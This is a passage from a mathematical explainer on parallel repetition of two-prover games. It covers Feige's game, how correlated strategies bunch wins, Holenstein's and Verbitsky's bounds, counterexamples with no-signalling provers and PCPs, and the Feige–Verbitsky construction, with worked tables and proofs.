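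We fix Bob's two questions and let Alice's vary over their four combinations. To win as AA, Bob must state both of Alice's bits, so he needs a different answer for each combination. The four probabilities of an AA win therefore add up to at most the probability that Bob names Alice twice. To win as AB, the only one of Alice's bits he must state is x₁, so the same answer can win for both values of x₂, and the four probabilities add up to at most twice the probability that his names are AB. The same argument applies to BA, with x₂ in place of x₁.

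By symmetry, if we fix Alice's questions and sum the probability of a BB win over Bob's questions, the total is at most the probability that Alice names Bob twice. For AB and BA wins, each total is again at most twice the probability that she names the provers in that order.

We now use Bob's bound for AA, Alice's bound for BB, and the average of their two bounds for AB and BA, which cancels the factor of 2. Each of Bob's four question combinations then contributes the probability that his names are AA, AB or BA, and each of Alice's four contributes the probability that her names are BB, AB or BA. Each of these eight probabilities is at most 1, so the total is at most 8, and the players win with probability at most 8/16 = 1/2.

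| | One copy | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| **Feige–Lovász game:** ordinary provers | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| entangled provers | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| no-signalling provers | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **Feige's game:** ordinary provers | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| entangled provers | 9/16 | 1/2 |
| no-signalling provers | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A second copy of Feige's game therefore helps the verifier only slightly against entangled provers, lowering their best chance of winning from 9/16 to 1/2. If they used their best single-copy strategy twice, they would win both copies with probability only 81/256, about 0.32. They do better to ignore their entanglement and use Feige's strategy for ordinary provers.

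## How do the provers gain by linking their answers across coordinates?

With correlated strategies, the provers tend to lose several copies together, so they win all the copies more often than with independent strategies. They don't win more copies on average.

### The average number of wins

The argument behind val(G^n) ≤ v shows that the provers win any one coordinate of G^n with probability at most v, whatever strategy they use. Let Jᵢ be 1 if the provers win coordinate i and 0 if they lose it. The expected number of wins is

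E[J₁ + … + Jₙ] = Pr[J₁ = 1] + … + Pr[Jₙ = 1] ≤ nv.

The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when the terms depend on each other, so the provers cannot raise their expected number of wins above nv by linking their answers. They already reach nv by playing their best strategy for G in every coordinate.

A similar limit holds for several coordinates at once. *Sharp error tolerance of the monogamy-of-entanglement game* (2026) derives it for a family of quantum guessing games by fixing the questions outside a set S of coordinates and keeping only the answers inside S, which leaves a valid strategy for |S| copies. The provers therefore win all the coordinates in S with probability at most val(G^|S|). This limit is v for a single coordinate, but for two or more it can be larger than v^|S|, which leaves room for correlated strategies to gain.

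### Bunching the wins and losses

Feige's game has value 1/2, so no strategy for two copies wins more than one copy on average. The table compares three strategies that all reach this average. In the independent strategy, both provers name Alice in both copies, and Bob always guesses that her bit is 0. In Feige's strategy, both provers name Alice in copy 1 and Bob in copy 2, and Alice gives the bit x₁ in both copies while Bob gives y₂ in both. The third strategy is the same as Feige's except that Alice gives the opposite of x₁ in copy 2.

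| Strategy | Win both | Win exactly one | Win neither | Average wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Feige's | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Feige's, with Alice's second bit flipped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The verifier accepts only if the provers win both copies, so winning just one doesn't help them. Independent play wins exactly one copy half the time, while Feige's strategy always wins both or neither. With the flipped bit, the provers win copy 1 when x₁ = y₂ and copy 2 when x₁ ≠ y₂, so they always win exactly one copy. That strategy would pass with certainty if the verifier accepted after a single win.

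For any two copies,

Pr[win both] = Pr[win copy 1] × Pr[win copy 2] + Cov(J₁, J₂),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the provers tend to win the copies together. If they win each copy with probability v, the covariance is exactly their gain over v². It can be at most v − v², and it reaches this maximum when they always win both copies or neither. In Feige's game the gain is 1/4.

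Bunching can also make the provers less likely to win a single copy or a pair of copies. In Fortnow's game, swapping the questions lowers the chance of winning each copy from 1/2 to 3/8, so the product falls from 16/64 to 9/64. The covariance adds 15/64, for a total of 24/64, or 3/8. Three copies of Feige's game involve a similar trade. The provers could link two copies, play the third separately, and win all three with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Schmidt and colleagues show that the highest probability the provers can achieve is 5/16. The strategy that reaches it wins the first two copies together less often than Feige's strategy does, but whenever it wins those two, it also wins the third.

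The provers can bunch their losses on a much larger scale in the odd cycle game, the two-colouring test on a ring of m nodes. They lose one copy with probability at least 1/(2m), so in n copies any strategy loses at least n/(2m) copies on average. But Raz describes a strategy whose chance of losing any copy is at most about √n/m, up to a constant factor. When this strategy does lose, it must therefore lose on the order of √n copies on average. A strategy that plays each copy independently usually loses just one when it loses, as long as n is small compared with m.

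### What a win in one copy implies about the other

The chance of winning both copies is the chance of winning copy 1 times the chance of winning copy 2 given a win in copy 1. For Feige's strategy this is 1/2 × 1. Rao and Moharrami (2010), in *Lecture 10 + additional notes*, explain the second factor by looking at the questions in the cases where the provers win copy 1. In those cases y₂ always equals x₁, so Alice, who knows x₁, in effect knows Bob's question in copy 2, although nobody has sent it to her. Her answer in copy 2, "Bob, x₁", is therefore always right.

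Alice can't tell whether she is in one of those cases, but she can answer copy 2 as though the provers had won copy 1. If they lost copy 1, the verifier will reject whatever she says in copy 2. This strategy doesn't work in sequential repetition, because the verifier draws y₂ only after copy 1 is over, so Bob can't base his first answer on y₂.

A win in copy 1 can make copy 2 easier in two separate ways, and Fortnow's game shows both. Under swapping, the provers win on six question combinations. In those six, the question pair in copy 2 is (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0) equally often and never (1, 1), the pair nobody can win. First, then, the questions in copy 2 become easier, so provers who answered it from its own questions alone would win it with probability 2/3, up from 1/2. Second, linking the answers across the copies raises this probability to 1.

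Given a win in copy 1 of Feige's game, x₂ and y₂ are still independent fair coin tosses, so the questions in copy 2 are no easier. The whole gain comes from the link between y₂ and Alice's question in copy 1.

### Why a single prover gains nothing

A single prover in a one-round game can also make its wins coincide, but its best chance of winning all n copies stays exactly v^n. Suppose half of the verifier's questions are easy and half are impossible, so v = 1/2. In two copies, the prover could deliberately fail each copy whenever the other copy's question is impossible. It would then win both copies with probability 1/4 and neither with probability 3/4, so a win in copy 1 would guarantee a win in copy 2.

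But it would also get 1/4 by answering as well as it can in each copy. It has only given up the cases where it wins just one copy, which lowers its average from 1 win to 1/2.

Once a single prover has settled on its answers, the only remaining randomness is the verifier's secret coins, so a win in copy 1 gives no information about copy 2. Two provers can gain by linking their answers because neither sees the other's questions. In Feige's game, a single prover who saw all four questions would not need to guess and would always win.

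### How far a win can shift the other questions

The provers can't repeat this gain in every coordinate. If they play 100 copies of Feige's game in linked pairs, a win in copy 1 guarantees a win in copy 2 but has no effect on the other 98.

Holenstein uses a general lemma, which he credits essentially to Raz, to limit how much a win can change the questions elsewhere. Let W be any event that has probability p, such as the event that the provers win a certain set of copies. For each coordinate j, let dⱼ be the statistical distance between the distribution of the question pair (xⱼ, yⱼ) before and after we condition on W. This distance is the largest amount by which the probability of any set of question pairs changes. Then

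d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ² ≤ log(1/p),

and it follows that the average of the dⱼ is at most √(log(1/p)/n).

The total shift doesn't grow with n, so the more copies there are, the less the questions in an average copy can shift. Suppose the provers win ten particular copies out of 1,000 with probability 1/1,000. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10, so the average distance is at most about √(10/1,000) = 0.1. Some coordinate must therefore have questions distributed nearly as they were when the verifier drew them.

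The proof measures change by relative entropy, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an outcome, taken over the new distribution. It has three steps:

1. Conditioning on an event of probability p multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 1/p. The relative entropy for all the questions together is therefore at most log(1/p).
2. The verifier draws the question pairs independently, so the relative entropies for the separate coordinates add up to at most this total.
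3. In each coordinate, the square of the statistical distance is at most the relative entropy.

Holenstein illustrates the lemma with n fair coin tosses. Let W be the event that at least a fraction 1/2 + ε of them come up heads. Given W, each coin comes up heads with probability at least 1/2 + ε, so every dⱼ is at least ε. The lemma then gives nε² ≤ log(1/p), or p ≤ 2^(−nε²). This is a version of Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that the total of many independent trials strays far from its expected value. Since that bound is close to the true probability, the lemma can't be improved by much.

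### Why a fresh coordinate is not enough

Winning some coordinates can raise the provers' chance of winning another well above v, even if it leaves the distribution of that coordinate's questions unchanged. In two copies of Feige's game, conditioning on a win in copy 1 does not change the distribution of the questions in copy 2, so d₂ = 0, yet the provers are then certain to win copy 2.

To prove that they win coordinate j with probability near v, we have to show that they could otherwise beat the original game. Suppose they are playing a single copy and receive (x, y). They put these questions in coordinate j and invent questions for all the others, as in the proof that val(G^n) ≤ v. This time, though, the invented questions must look the way they do when the provers have won the copies in W. If the provers could manage this with an error of at most ε, they would win the single copy with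 probability at least Pr[win j, given W] − ε. Since they can't win it with probability above v,

Pr[win j, given W] ≤ v + ε.

But the provers have to invent the questions without communicating. In two copies of Feige's game, with the real questions in copy 2, they win copy 1 only if x₁ = y. Alice has to supply x₁ without knowing y.

Holenstein gives an example in which this obstacle is easy to get around. Suppose Alice's and Bob's questions in each coordinate both contain the same random bit, and the provers win a certain copy whenever the n shared bits have an even sum. Given this win, each bit on its own is still a fair coin toss, so no coordinate has shifted. But the sum of the other n − 1 bits must now have the same parity as the bit in the real question. Provers who invented those bits without looking at their real questions would get the parity wrong half the time. Both provers see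 the real bit, though, so they can choose the others to match.

Braverman and Garg (2014) give a harder case in *Small value parallel repetition for general games*. Suppose the questions are numbers and the provers win when the sum of all their questions is a multiple of M, which happens with probability 1/M. To invent question pairs for the other coordinates, they would need to know x + y modulo M, but Alice knows only her question x and Bob only his question y.

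If all the questions are independent and uniform modulo M, the provers can still invent the other questions without either of them learning x + y. Before the game, they draw a random number t. Alice invents her other questions so that all of hers add up to t modulo M, and Bob invents his so that all of his add up to −t. The total is then a multiple of M, and the questions have exactly the right distribution.

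This relies on xⱼ and yⱼ being independent within each coordinate. In most games they aren't, and provers who sampled their own questions privately would lose the correlation. The general proofs therefore have the provers use shared randomness to generate at least one of the two questions for each coordinate outside W, so that both know it. Each prover then samples their own missing questions privately, which preserves the correlation because the other question in each pair is already fixed. For the coordinates in W, the provers also generate the answers jointly, which is one reason the bounds depend on the answer length.

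Even the jointly generated part can depend slightly on the real questions. Alice can work out its distribution given x, and Bob can work it out given y, but the two distributions may differ. The provers can handle this with correlated sampling. *Communication for Generating Correlation* (Sudan, Tyagi and Watanabe, 2019) describes this as a way for two parties to draw the same sample from slightly different distributions without communicating. The provers share a long list of random entries, each containing a possible value and a random threshold between 0 and 1. Each prover takes the first value whose probability in their own distribution exceeds its threshold. If the distributions are at distance d, the provers choose different values with probability at most 2d/(1 + d), which is about 0.18 for d = 0.1.

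Holenstein combines these steps to show that for any m copies there is another copy j with

Pr[win j, given wins in the m copies] ≤ v + 15 × √((m log s + log(1/p)) / (n − m)),

where p is the probability of winning the m copies and s is the answer size. This is the inequality from which he derives the exponential fall in the value of n copies. The constants are large. For Feige's game, with s = 16, m = 1 and p = 1/2, the right-hand side is below 1 only if there are more than 4,501 copies. Getting within 0.1 of v takes more than 112,000.

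Rao extends the argument to bound the probability that the provers win far more copies than expected. After any event that depends only on a small set of copies and isn't too unlikely, most of the other copies remain hard to win. So if a referee checks randomly chosen copies one at a time, the provers' chance of winning the next copy is at most about v, unless the earlier results were very unlikely. The referee will therefore rarely count many more wins than a fraction v. Since a small random sample usually reflects the whole, Rao concludes that for any δ > 0, the probability of winning more than a fraction v + δ of the copies falls exponentially with n.

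Bunching can still make that fall much slower. *Sharp error tolerance of the monogamy-of-entanglement game* shows that if s copies have value at most v^s for every s, the number of wins obeys the same Chernoff bound as independent tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability v. For example, provers who guess 100 hidden fair coins get at least 80 right with probability about 1 in 1.8 billion. In 100 copies of Feige's game, provers who link the copies in pairs win at least 80 copies if they win at least 40 of the 50 pairs, which happens with probability about 1 in 84,000.

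## Can a game keep its value however often it is repeated?

If a two-prover game has a value below 1, the value of n copies tends to 0 as n grows, even in games like Feige's, where two copies have the same value as one. Oleg Verbitsky proved this in 1994, about a year before Raz first presented his proof that the value falls exponentially. Verbitsky's proof is short, but it relies on a deep theorem about patterns in large sets of words.

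### Question lists as words

Suppose the verifier chooses uniformly from q question pairs, numbered 1 to q. The question pairs in n copies then form a word of n letters, and all qⁿ words are equally likely. Fix a strategy for G^n and let W be the set of words on which it wins every copy. The provers win with probability |W|/qⁿ.

A combinatorial line is a set of q words made from one template, which has a letter or a star in each position and at least one star. Filling all the stars with 1, then all of them with 2, and so on up to q gives the q words. For q = 3, the template 1\*3\* gives the line 1131, 1232, 1333.

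Two copies of the Feige–Lovász game make a small example. Call the question pair (0, 0) letter 1, (0, 1) letter 2 and (1, 0) letter 3. When the provers swap their questions, they win on six of the nine words:

| | Second letter 1 | Second letter 2 | Second letter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First letter 1** | lose | win | win |
| **First letter 2** | win | win | lose |
| **First letter 3** | win | lose | win |

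The lines here are the three rows, the three columns and the diagonal 11, 22, 33. Each contains a loss, so W contains no complete line. No larger set avoids lines, because a set of seven words leaves out only two and so contains a whole row.

As words get longer, a set without combinatorial lines can contain only a smaller fraction of them. With two letters, the largest such set contains half of the words of length 2, about 25% of the words of length 10 and about 8% of the words of length 100. The density Hales–Jewett theorem, which Furstenberg and Katznelson proved in 1991, extends this to every alphabet. For any number of letters q and any δ > 0, every set that contains at least a fraction δ of the words of length n contains a combinatorial line if n is large enough.

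### Verbitsky's argument

Suppose that val(G) is below 1 but val(G^n) stays above some constant δ for every n. Choose n large enough for the theorem to apply to q and δ. The best strategy for G^n then wins on a set W that contains more than a fraction δ of the words, so W contains a line. Alice and Bob can work out its template before the game starts and use it to play a single copy of G:

1. Alice receives x and writes it into every starred copy. In each of the other copies, she writes her half of the question pair that the template fixes there.
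2. Bob does the same with y.
3. Each of them applies the strategy for G^n to their list and sends back only the answer for one particular starred copy, which they chose in advance.

If (x, y) is question pair number k, the two lists together form the word obtained by replacing every star with k. This word is on the line and therefore in W, so the provers win all n copies, including the one whose answers they send. This holds for every k, so they win G with certainty, which contradicts val(G) < 1.

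With the template 1\*3\* in the Feige–Lovász game, for example, Alice turns her question x into the list (0, x, 1, x) and Bob turns his question y into (0, y, 0, y). If a strategy won all four copies on 1131, 1232 and 1333, they could use it to win a single copy every time, which is impossible. So every strategy for four copies loses on at least one of these three words.

Here the provers need only q winning question lists, typical or not, whereas in the proofs based on conditioning they had to invent lists that looked typical of a win. The questions in the unstarred copies are constants, and each prover fills the starred copies with a question they already hold.

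*Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics* (Mittal, 2025) also covers games whose question pairs are not equally likely. In the dinner game, the least likely of the nine pairs has probability 1/12. The verifier could therefore draw each copy's questions by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability 9 × 1/12 = 3/4. After heads it picks any of the nine pairs with equal probability, and after tails it picks one of the three pairs that ask both suspects about the same guest. To win all n copies, the provers must win the roughly 3n/4 copies with heads, where the question pairs are equally likely. The value therefore still tends to 0, but the bound on it is the one for about 3n/4 copies instead of n.

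The argument also works for three or more provers, since each can fill in the template alone. It does not use the answers, so it holds for any number of possible answers.

### How slow is the guaranteed fall?

Let r_q(n) be the largest fraction of the words of length n that a set without a line can contain. Verbitsky's argument gives

val(G^n) ≤ r_q(n)

when the q question pairs are equally likely. For two copies of the Feige–Lovász game, this bound is exactly right, since both sides are 2/3. For large n, what it guarantees depends on what mathematicians can prove about r_q(n).

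Furstenberg and Katznelson's proof gives no rate, as *On Approximability of Satisfiable k-CSPs* (2024) notes. The first rates came from the Polymath project, a large online collaboration, in a 2012 paper. *The Lens of Abelian Embeddings* (2026) describes them as inverse-tower type. A tower is a stack of exponentials, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on, and its inverse counts how many times one must take the logarithm of n to get down to 1. For n = 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, that count is five. For general alphabets, Mittal gives a weaker guarantee of 1/α(n), where α is an inverse of the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower.

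*Reasonable Bounds for Combinatorial Lines of Length Three* (Bhangale, Khot and colleagues, 2024) proved that, for three letters, r₃(n) is at most 1/(log log log log n)^c for some constant c > 0. This bound applies to the Feige–Lovász game, but not to Feige's game or CHSH, which have four question pairs. It greatly improves on an inverse tower bound but still falls extremely slowly. The fourfold logarithm reaches 4 only when n is 2 to the power 2^65,536.

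In *Hales-Jewett Numbers Revisited*, Shelah (2026) claims a bound, for every alphabet size, that replaces the Ackermann function with one obtained by iterating the tower function. If the proof is correct, it improves Verbitsky's rate for all games. The preprint is very new, so the claim should count as provisional until other specialists have checked it.

Better versions of the theorem can't make this argument prove an exponential fall. Bhangale and colleagues cite a construction of sets without lines whose density is roughly

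exp(−(log n)^(1/⌈log₂ q⌉)).

For three or four letters the exponent is 1/2, so the density falls more slowly than 1/n^a for any a > 0. For three or more question pairs, an argument that uses only lines therefore cannot show that the value falls as fast as 1/n^a for any a > 0.

But a line is a more special pattern than the provers need. They only need a set of q winning question lists such that, in some copy i, the lists run through all q question pairs and each prover's question determines that prover's whole list. Mittal, following Feige and Verbitsky, calls such a set a forbidden subgraph. Every line is a forbidden subgraph, but so are many other sets.

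Looking for these more general patterns gives a much faster rate when the verifier's two questions are independent fair coin tosses, as in CHSH and Fortnow's game. Suppose a strategy for n copies wins with probability w. Draw two question lists for Alice and two for Bob at random. The strategy wins on all four combinations of their lists with probability at least w⁴, by two uses of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If there is a copy in which Alice's two lists differ and Bob's two lists also differ, the four combinations are a forbidden subgraph. Each prover could then pick the list that matches their real question in that copy, and they would always win a single game. Since val(G) is below 1, the strategy can win on all four combinations only when there is no such copy. The chance of this is 3/4 for each copy and (3/4)ⁿ for all of them. Hence w⁴ ≤ (3/4)ⁿ, or

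val(G^n) ≤ (3/4)^(n/4),

which is about 0.93ⁿ. Cai, Condon and Lipton had already used forbidden subgraphs to prove an exponential fall for all free games, according to Mittal.

### Raz's theorem and Holenstein's explicit bound

Raz presented his theorem in 1995 and published it in full in 1998. Raz, in *A Counterexample to Strong Parallel Repetition*, restates it for a game of value 1 − ε, with ε at most 1/2:

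val(G^n) ≤ (1 − ε^c)^(Ω(n/log s)).

Here c is a universal constant, log s is the answer length, and Ω hides a constant factor. Raz's original proof gives c = 32. Holenstein lowered c to 3 and made every constant explicit:

val(G^n) ≤ (1 − (1 − v)³/6000)^(n/log s).

Unlike Verbitsky's bound, this one weakens as the answers get longer. Holenstein writes that a more careful analysis would improve the constant 6000, but that he does not know whether the exponent 3 can be reduced.

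There is no such general theorem for three or more provers. Braverman and Minzer (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games*, still give Verbitsky's result as the best for general games. They prove that the value falls exponentially with repetition for games in which the verifier checks only the sum of the provers' answers. Girish, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Parallel Repetition for the GHZ Game*, write that researchers generally attribute the weakness of Verbitsky's bound to current proof techniques and do not expect games with many provers to behave so differently from two-prover games.

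### Many copies of Feige's game

In Feige's game, where both provers must name the same prover and give that prover's bit, v = 1/2 and each prover has four possible answers. There are therefore 16 answer pairs, and log s = 4. Holenstein's bound becomes

val(G^n) ≤ (1 − 1/48,000)^(n/4),

which falls to 1/4 only after 266,166 copies. Describing the same game with three answers per prover (guess 0, guess 1 or pass) changes log s to about 3.17 and brings the number down to about 211,000, although the provers' chances are exactly the same.

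The provers can link the copies in pairs and play any leftover copy by itself. They then win all n copies with probability (1/2)^⌈n/2⌉, which is 1/4 for both three and four copies. Schmidt and colleagues found that the exact value for three copies is slightly higher, at 5/16.

A counting argument shows that linking copies in pairs is the best strategy whenever n is even. The provers win a copy only if they give the same answer and its claim is true, so to win all n copies they must both send the same list c of n true claims. Suppose c names Alice in k copies and Bob in the other n − k. Let a_c be the number of question lists for which Alice sends c and its claims about her bits are true, and let b_c be the corresponding number for Bob. The provers win by sending c on exactly a_c × b_c combinations of questions.

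The claims in c fix k of Alice's bits and n − k of Bob's, so a_c is at most 2^(n−k) and b_c is at most 2^k. Their product is therefore at most 2ⁿ. Since the geometric mean of two numbers is never larger than their average,

a_c × b_c = √(a_c b_c) × √(a_c b_c) ≤ 2^(n/2) × (a_c + b_c)/2.

Now add this up over all possible lists c. Alice sends only one answer list for each of her 2ⁿ question lists, so the numbers a_c add up to at most 2ⁿ, and so do the numbers b_c. The provers therefore win on at most 2^(n/2) × 2ⁿ of the 4ⁿ combinations, and

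val(G^n) ≤ 2^(−n/2).

For even n, linking the copies in pairs achieves the upper bound of 2^(−n/2), so the value is 1/2 for two copies, 1/4 for four and 1/8 for six. For odd n above 3, the value lies between 5/4 × 2^(−(n+1)/2) and 2^(−n/2). With five copies, for example, it is between 0.156 and 0.177. The multiplicative substitute for the value in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* also gives a factor of 1/√2 per copy for this game.

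The table compares how many copies the verifier needs to reduce the provers' chance of winning to a given level. The first column of numbers is based on the false assumption that the provers can do no better than play the copies independently.

| Chance of passing at most | If independent play were best | Actually needed | Enough by Holenstein's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 4 | 266,166 |
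| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 20 | about 1.33 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 40 | about 2.65 million |

Correlated strategies double the number of copies the verifier needs. Holenstein's number is much larger because his bound must hold for every game with the same value and answer length, and because he did not try to optimise the constants.

### Where repetition does less, or nothing

With three provers and no-signalling strategies, the winning probability can stay the same however many times a game is repeated in parallel. Holmgren and Yang (2017), in *(A Counterexample to) Parallel Repetition for Non-Signaling Multi-Player Games*, prove this for the anti-correlation game. The verifier selects two of the three provers at random and tells each prover only whether it was selected. The selected provers each answer with a bit and win if their bits differ. No strategy wins with probability above 2/3,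 because among three bits at most two of the three pairs can differ.

In n copies, the no-signalling strategy makes one random choice for all the copies. With probability 2/3, the selected provers' bits differ in every copy, and with probability 1/3 they agree in every copy. The bits are otherwise random, so each prover alone sees only fair coin tosses. For any two provers, there is a 2/3 probability that their bits differ in every copy where the verifier selected both, whatever the third prover received. The no-signalling condition also requires answers to questions that the verifier never asks, such as those that select all three provers, and Holmgren and Yang define suitable ones. The strategy wins all n copies with probability 2/3 for every n.

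Holenstein proved that if a two-prover game has a no-signalling value below 1, that value falls exponentially under repetition. Even in the three-prover anti-correlation game, the value for ordinary provers eventually falls exponentially, though according to Mittal it is still 2/3 for three copies.

Repetition can even make a test easier to pass if the verifier reads a written proof instead of questioning separate provers. A probabilistically checkable proof is a table, of which the verifier reads only a few random entries. In the repeated version, each entry of a larger table answers a list of queries. *On Parallel Repetition of PCPs* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2023) shows that the chance of accepting a false claim can rise towards 1 as the number of copies grows.

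One example is a table that is supposed to colour a graph's vertices with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The verifier picks a random edge and reads the colours of its two ends. Take four vertices, all joined to each other, which can't be coloured this way. The best table for one copy satisfies five of the six edges, so the error is 5/6. For t copies, the verifier picks t edges, reads the colours of the t lower-numbered ends in one entry, and reads those of the t higher-numbered ends in another. A cheater can fill in "all red" for every list that contains vertex 1 and "all blue" for every other list. Vertex 1 is never the higher-numbered end, so the second entry is always blue, and the cheater passes whenever the first is red. This happens if at least one chosen edge touches vertex 1, which has probability 1 − (1/2)^t. The probability is 7/8 for three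 copies, more than the 5/6 for one copy, and about 0.999 for ten.

This doesn't contradict Verbitsky's theorem. In the corresponding game, two separate provers answer the same queries, so one can always say red and the other always blue, which gives the game value 1. Chiesa and colleagues prove that the error of the repeated table tends to 0 exactly when the corresponding game has value below 1. The error always falls exponentially if the verifier also checks that any query appearing in more than one copy gets the same answer each time.

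The value of the odd cycle game falls exponentially under repetition, but more slowly than (1 − ε)ⁿ. One copy on a ring of m nodes has value 1 − ε, where ε = 1/(2m). Any two-colouring of the ring has a break, an edge whose ends have the same colour, and the provers lose if the verifier asks about that edge. If they fix the breaks in advance and play 2m copies independently, they win them all with probability about 37%.

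In Raz's strategy, the provers choose the breaks after seeing their questions. For each copy, each prover draws a random edge with probability proportional to the square of its distance from their node, so the break is usually far from that node. The two provers' nodes are the same or adjacent, so they draw from nearly the same distribution, and with correlated sampling they usually pick the same edges. Over n copies, the total difference between their distributions grows like √n/m, because the squares of the small differences add up. The provers therefore lose with probability at most a constant times √n/m. For 2m copies this is on the order of 1/√m, which is small for a long ring.

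Once n is larger than about m², the provers can split the copies into blocks of that order and use the strategy on each block. This gives

val(G^n) ≥ (1 − 1/(4m²))^(O(n)) = (1 − ε²)^(O(n)).

The number of copies the verifier needs therefore grows like m², whereas it would grow like m if the provers played each copy independently. This also means that the exponent 3 in Holenstein's bound can't be reduced below 2. Long answers don't cause the slowdown, because each prover's answer in this game is a single bit.

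## Why must the number of repetitions grow with the answer size?

In the bounds of Raz and Holenstein, the number of copies that is enough to reduce a game's value from 3/4 to 1/8 grows in proportion to the answer length log s. The games discussed so far give no evidence that this growth is necessary.

Feige and Verbitsky (1996), in *Error reduction by parallel repetition*, showed that the number of repetitions needed depends on the answer length. As Holenstein states their result, for infinitely many s there is a game with value at most 3/4 whose value is still at least 1/8 after on the order of log s / log log s copies. This number grows without limit as s grows, so no fixed number of copies reduces the error of every game from one constant to another, as Feige and Verbitsky note in the abstract of the journal version, *Error Reduction by Parallel Repetition* (2002).

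### Answering with a whole list of questions

In Feige's game, Alice's answer in copy 2 has room for one bit from copy 1. In the Feige–Verbitsky game, which Braverman and Garg describe, an answer has room for every question the prover has received.

The game has two parameters, k and r. A list is a sequence of r numbers between 1 and k. Before the game, everyone sees a table that marks some pairs of lists (one for Alice, one for Bob) as compatible.

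- The verifier draws x and y independently and uniformly from the numbers 1 to k, and sends x to Alice and y to Bob.
- Each prover answers with a list and a position between 1 and r.
- The verifier accepts if both provers name the same position, Alice's list has x at that position, Bob's list has y there, and the two lists are compatible.

In effect, each prover claims to have received r questions and points out which one is real. In a single copy of the game, each prover receives only one question and must invent the other r − 1 without knowing what the other prover's list will contain.

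In r copies, Alice and Bob each really have a list of r questions. In copy i, each of them sends the whole list and names position i. The positions then agree and the entries are right, so the only remaining check is whether the two lists are compatible. This check is the same in all r copies, so the provers either win every copy or lose every copy. They win with probability equal to the fraction of pairs of lists that the table marks as compatible.

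The table must therefore mark a sizable fraction of all pairs while keeping it hard for provers who get one question each to find compatible lists.

### The smallest case

With two possible questions, 0 and 1, and lists of length 2, each prover chooses one of 4 lists and one of 2 positions, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 answer pairs and the answer length is 6 bits. The following table marks 10 of the 16 pairs of lists as compatible.

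| | Bob 00 | Bob 01 | Bob 10 | Bob 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice 00** | no | no | yes | yes |
| **Alice 01** | no | yes | no | yes |
| **Alice 10** | yes | no | yes | yes |
| **Alice 11** | yes | yes | yes | no |

One copy has value 3/4. Each prover can name position 1 and send 01 if its question is 0 and 11 if it is 1. They then lose only when both questions are 1.

To win on all four question pairs, Alice and Bob would have to name the same position every time, since each of Alice's questions can occur with each of Bob's. They would need two rows that differ at that position and two columns that differ at that position, with "yes" in all four entries. Only two pairs of rows share two "yes" columns. Rows 00 and 10 share columns 10 and 11, but the rows differ only at position 1 and the columns only at position 2. Rows 10 and 11 share columns 00 and 10, but the rows differ only at position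 2 and the columns only at position 1. So no strategy always wins.

In two copies, the provers send their true lists and win both with probability 10/16, compared with 9/16 if they play the copies independently.

No table for this case can have more than 10 "yes" entries. Rows 00 and 11 differ at both positions, so if they shared two "yes" columns, the provers could always win a single copy, whichever position the columns differed at. The two rows therefore share at most one "yes" column, and together they have at most 4 + 1 = 5 "yes" entries. The same is true of rows 01 and 10.

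The 5/8 limit applies to two copies of any game with value below 1 whose questions are two independent fair coin tosses, not just the Feige–Verbitsky game. Given a strategy for the two copies, we call a pair of lists compatible if the strategy wins on it. If the resulting table contained one of the patterns above, the provers could always win a single copy, by Verbitsky's argument. That is impossible when the value is below 1, so the strategy wins with probability at most 5/8. CHSH also reaches this limit.

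Verbitsky showed that the winning question lists of a repeated game with value below 1 contain no forbidden subgraph. Feige and Verbitsky reverse this argument by starting from a set of lists with no forbidden subgraph and building a game in which the provers win on exactly those lists.

### Longer lists need more questions

Longer lists let the provers link more copies, but longer lists alone are not enough. When all question pairs are equally likely, Verbitsky's bound depends only on how many there are, so a game that resists many copies must have many possible questions as well as long answers.

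With more questions, a random table works. If we choose one eighth of all pairs of lists at random and mark them as compatible, the provers win r copies with probability at least 1/8 by sending their true lists.

It remains to show that one copy is still hard. A block is any choice of k lists for Alice and k lists for Bob. It contains k² pairs, and on average one eighth of them are compatible. The proof requires that in every block, fewer than 9/16 of the pairs are compatible.

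For a given block, there are at most 2^(k²) ways to pick out 9/16 of its pairs, and the pairs picked are all compatible with probability at most (1/8)^(9k²/16). The block therefore fails with probability at most

2^(k²) × 2^(−27k²/16) = 2^(−11k²/16).

There are k^r possible lists, so there are at most (k^r)^(2k) = 2^(2rk log k) blocks. The expected number of failing blocks is below 1 as long as

2r log k < 11k/16.

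Some table then has no failing block at all. This shows that a suitable table exists without producing one.

### Why one copy has value at most 3/4

Suppose the provers use a strategy for one copy with such a table. The proof, adapted from Braverman and Garg's, groups the provers' wins by the position they name. Let a_l be the number of questions on which Alice names position l, and let b_l be the same number for Bob. We can assume each prover's list has their real question at the position they name, since they lose otherwise.

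Alice's lists for position l are then all different, because each has a different number at that position. So are Bob's. The provers can win by naming l on at most a_l × b_l question pairs. They also win on fewer than 9k²/16 pairs, because each win uses a different compatible pair from a single block. The smaller of two numbers is at most their geometric mean, which gives

wins at position l ≤ √(a_l b_l × 9k²/16) = (3/4)k × √(a_l b_l) ≤ (3/4)k × (a_l + b_l)/2.

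The numbers a_l sum to at most k, and so do the numbers b_l. Over all positions, the provers therefore win on at most (3/4)k² of the k² question pairs, so the value is at most 3/4.

Getting around the limit on a block would require spreading the questions over many positions, but then the provers would often name different positions and lose.

For three values of k, the next table gives the largest r that satisfies the condition above. The last column is an upper bound on what independent play can achieve.

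| Questions per prover, k | Copies, r | Answer length, log s | Sending true lists wins all r with probability at least | Independent play wins all r with probability at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 10 | about 167 bits | 1/8 | about 1/18 |
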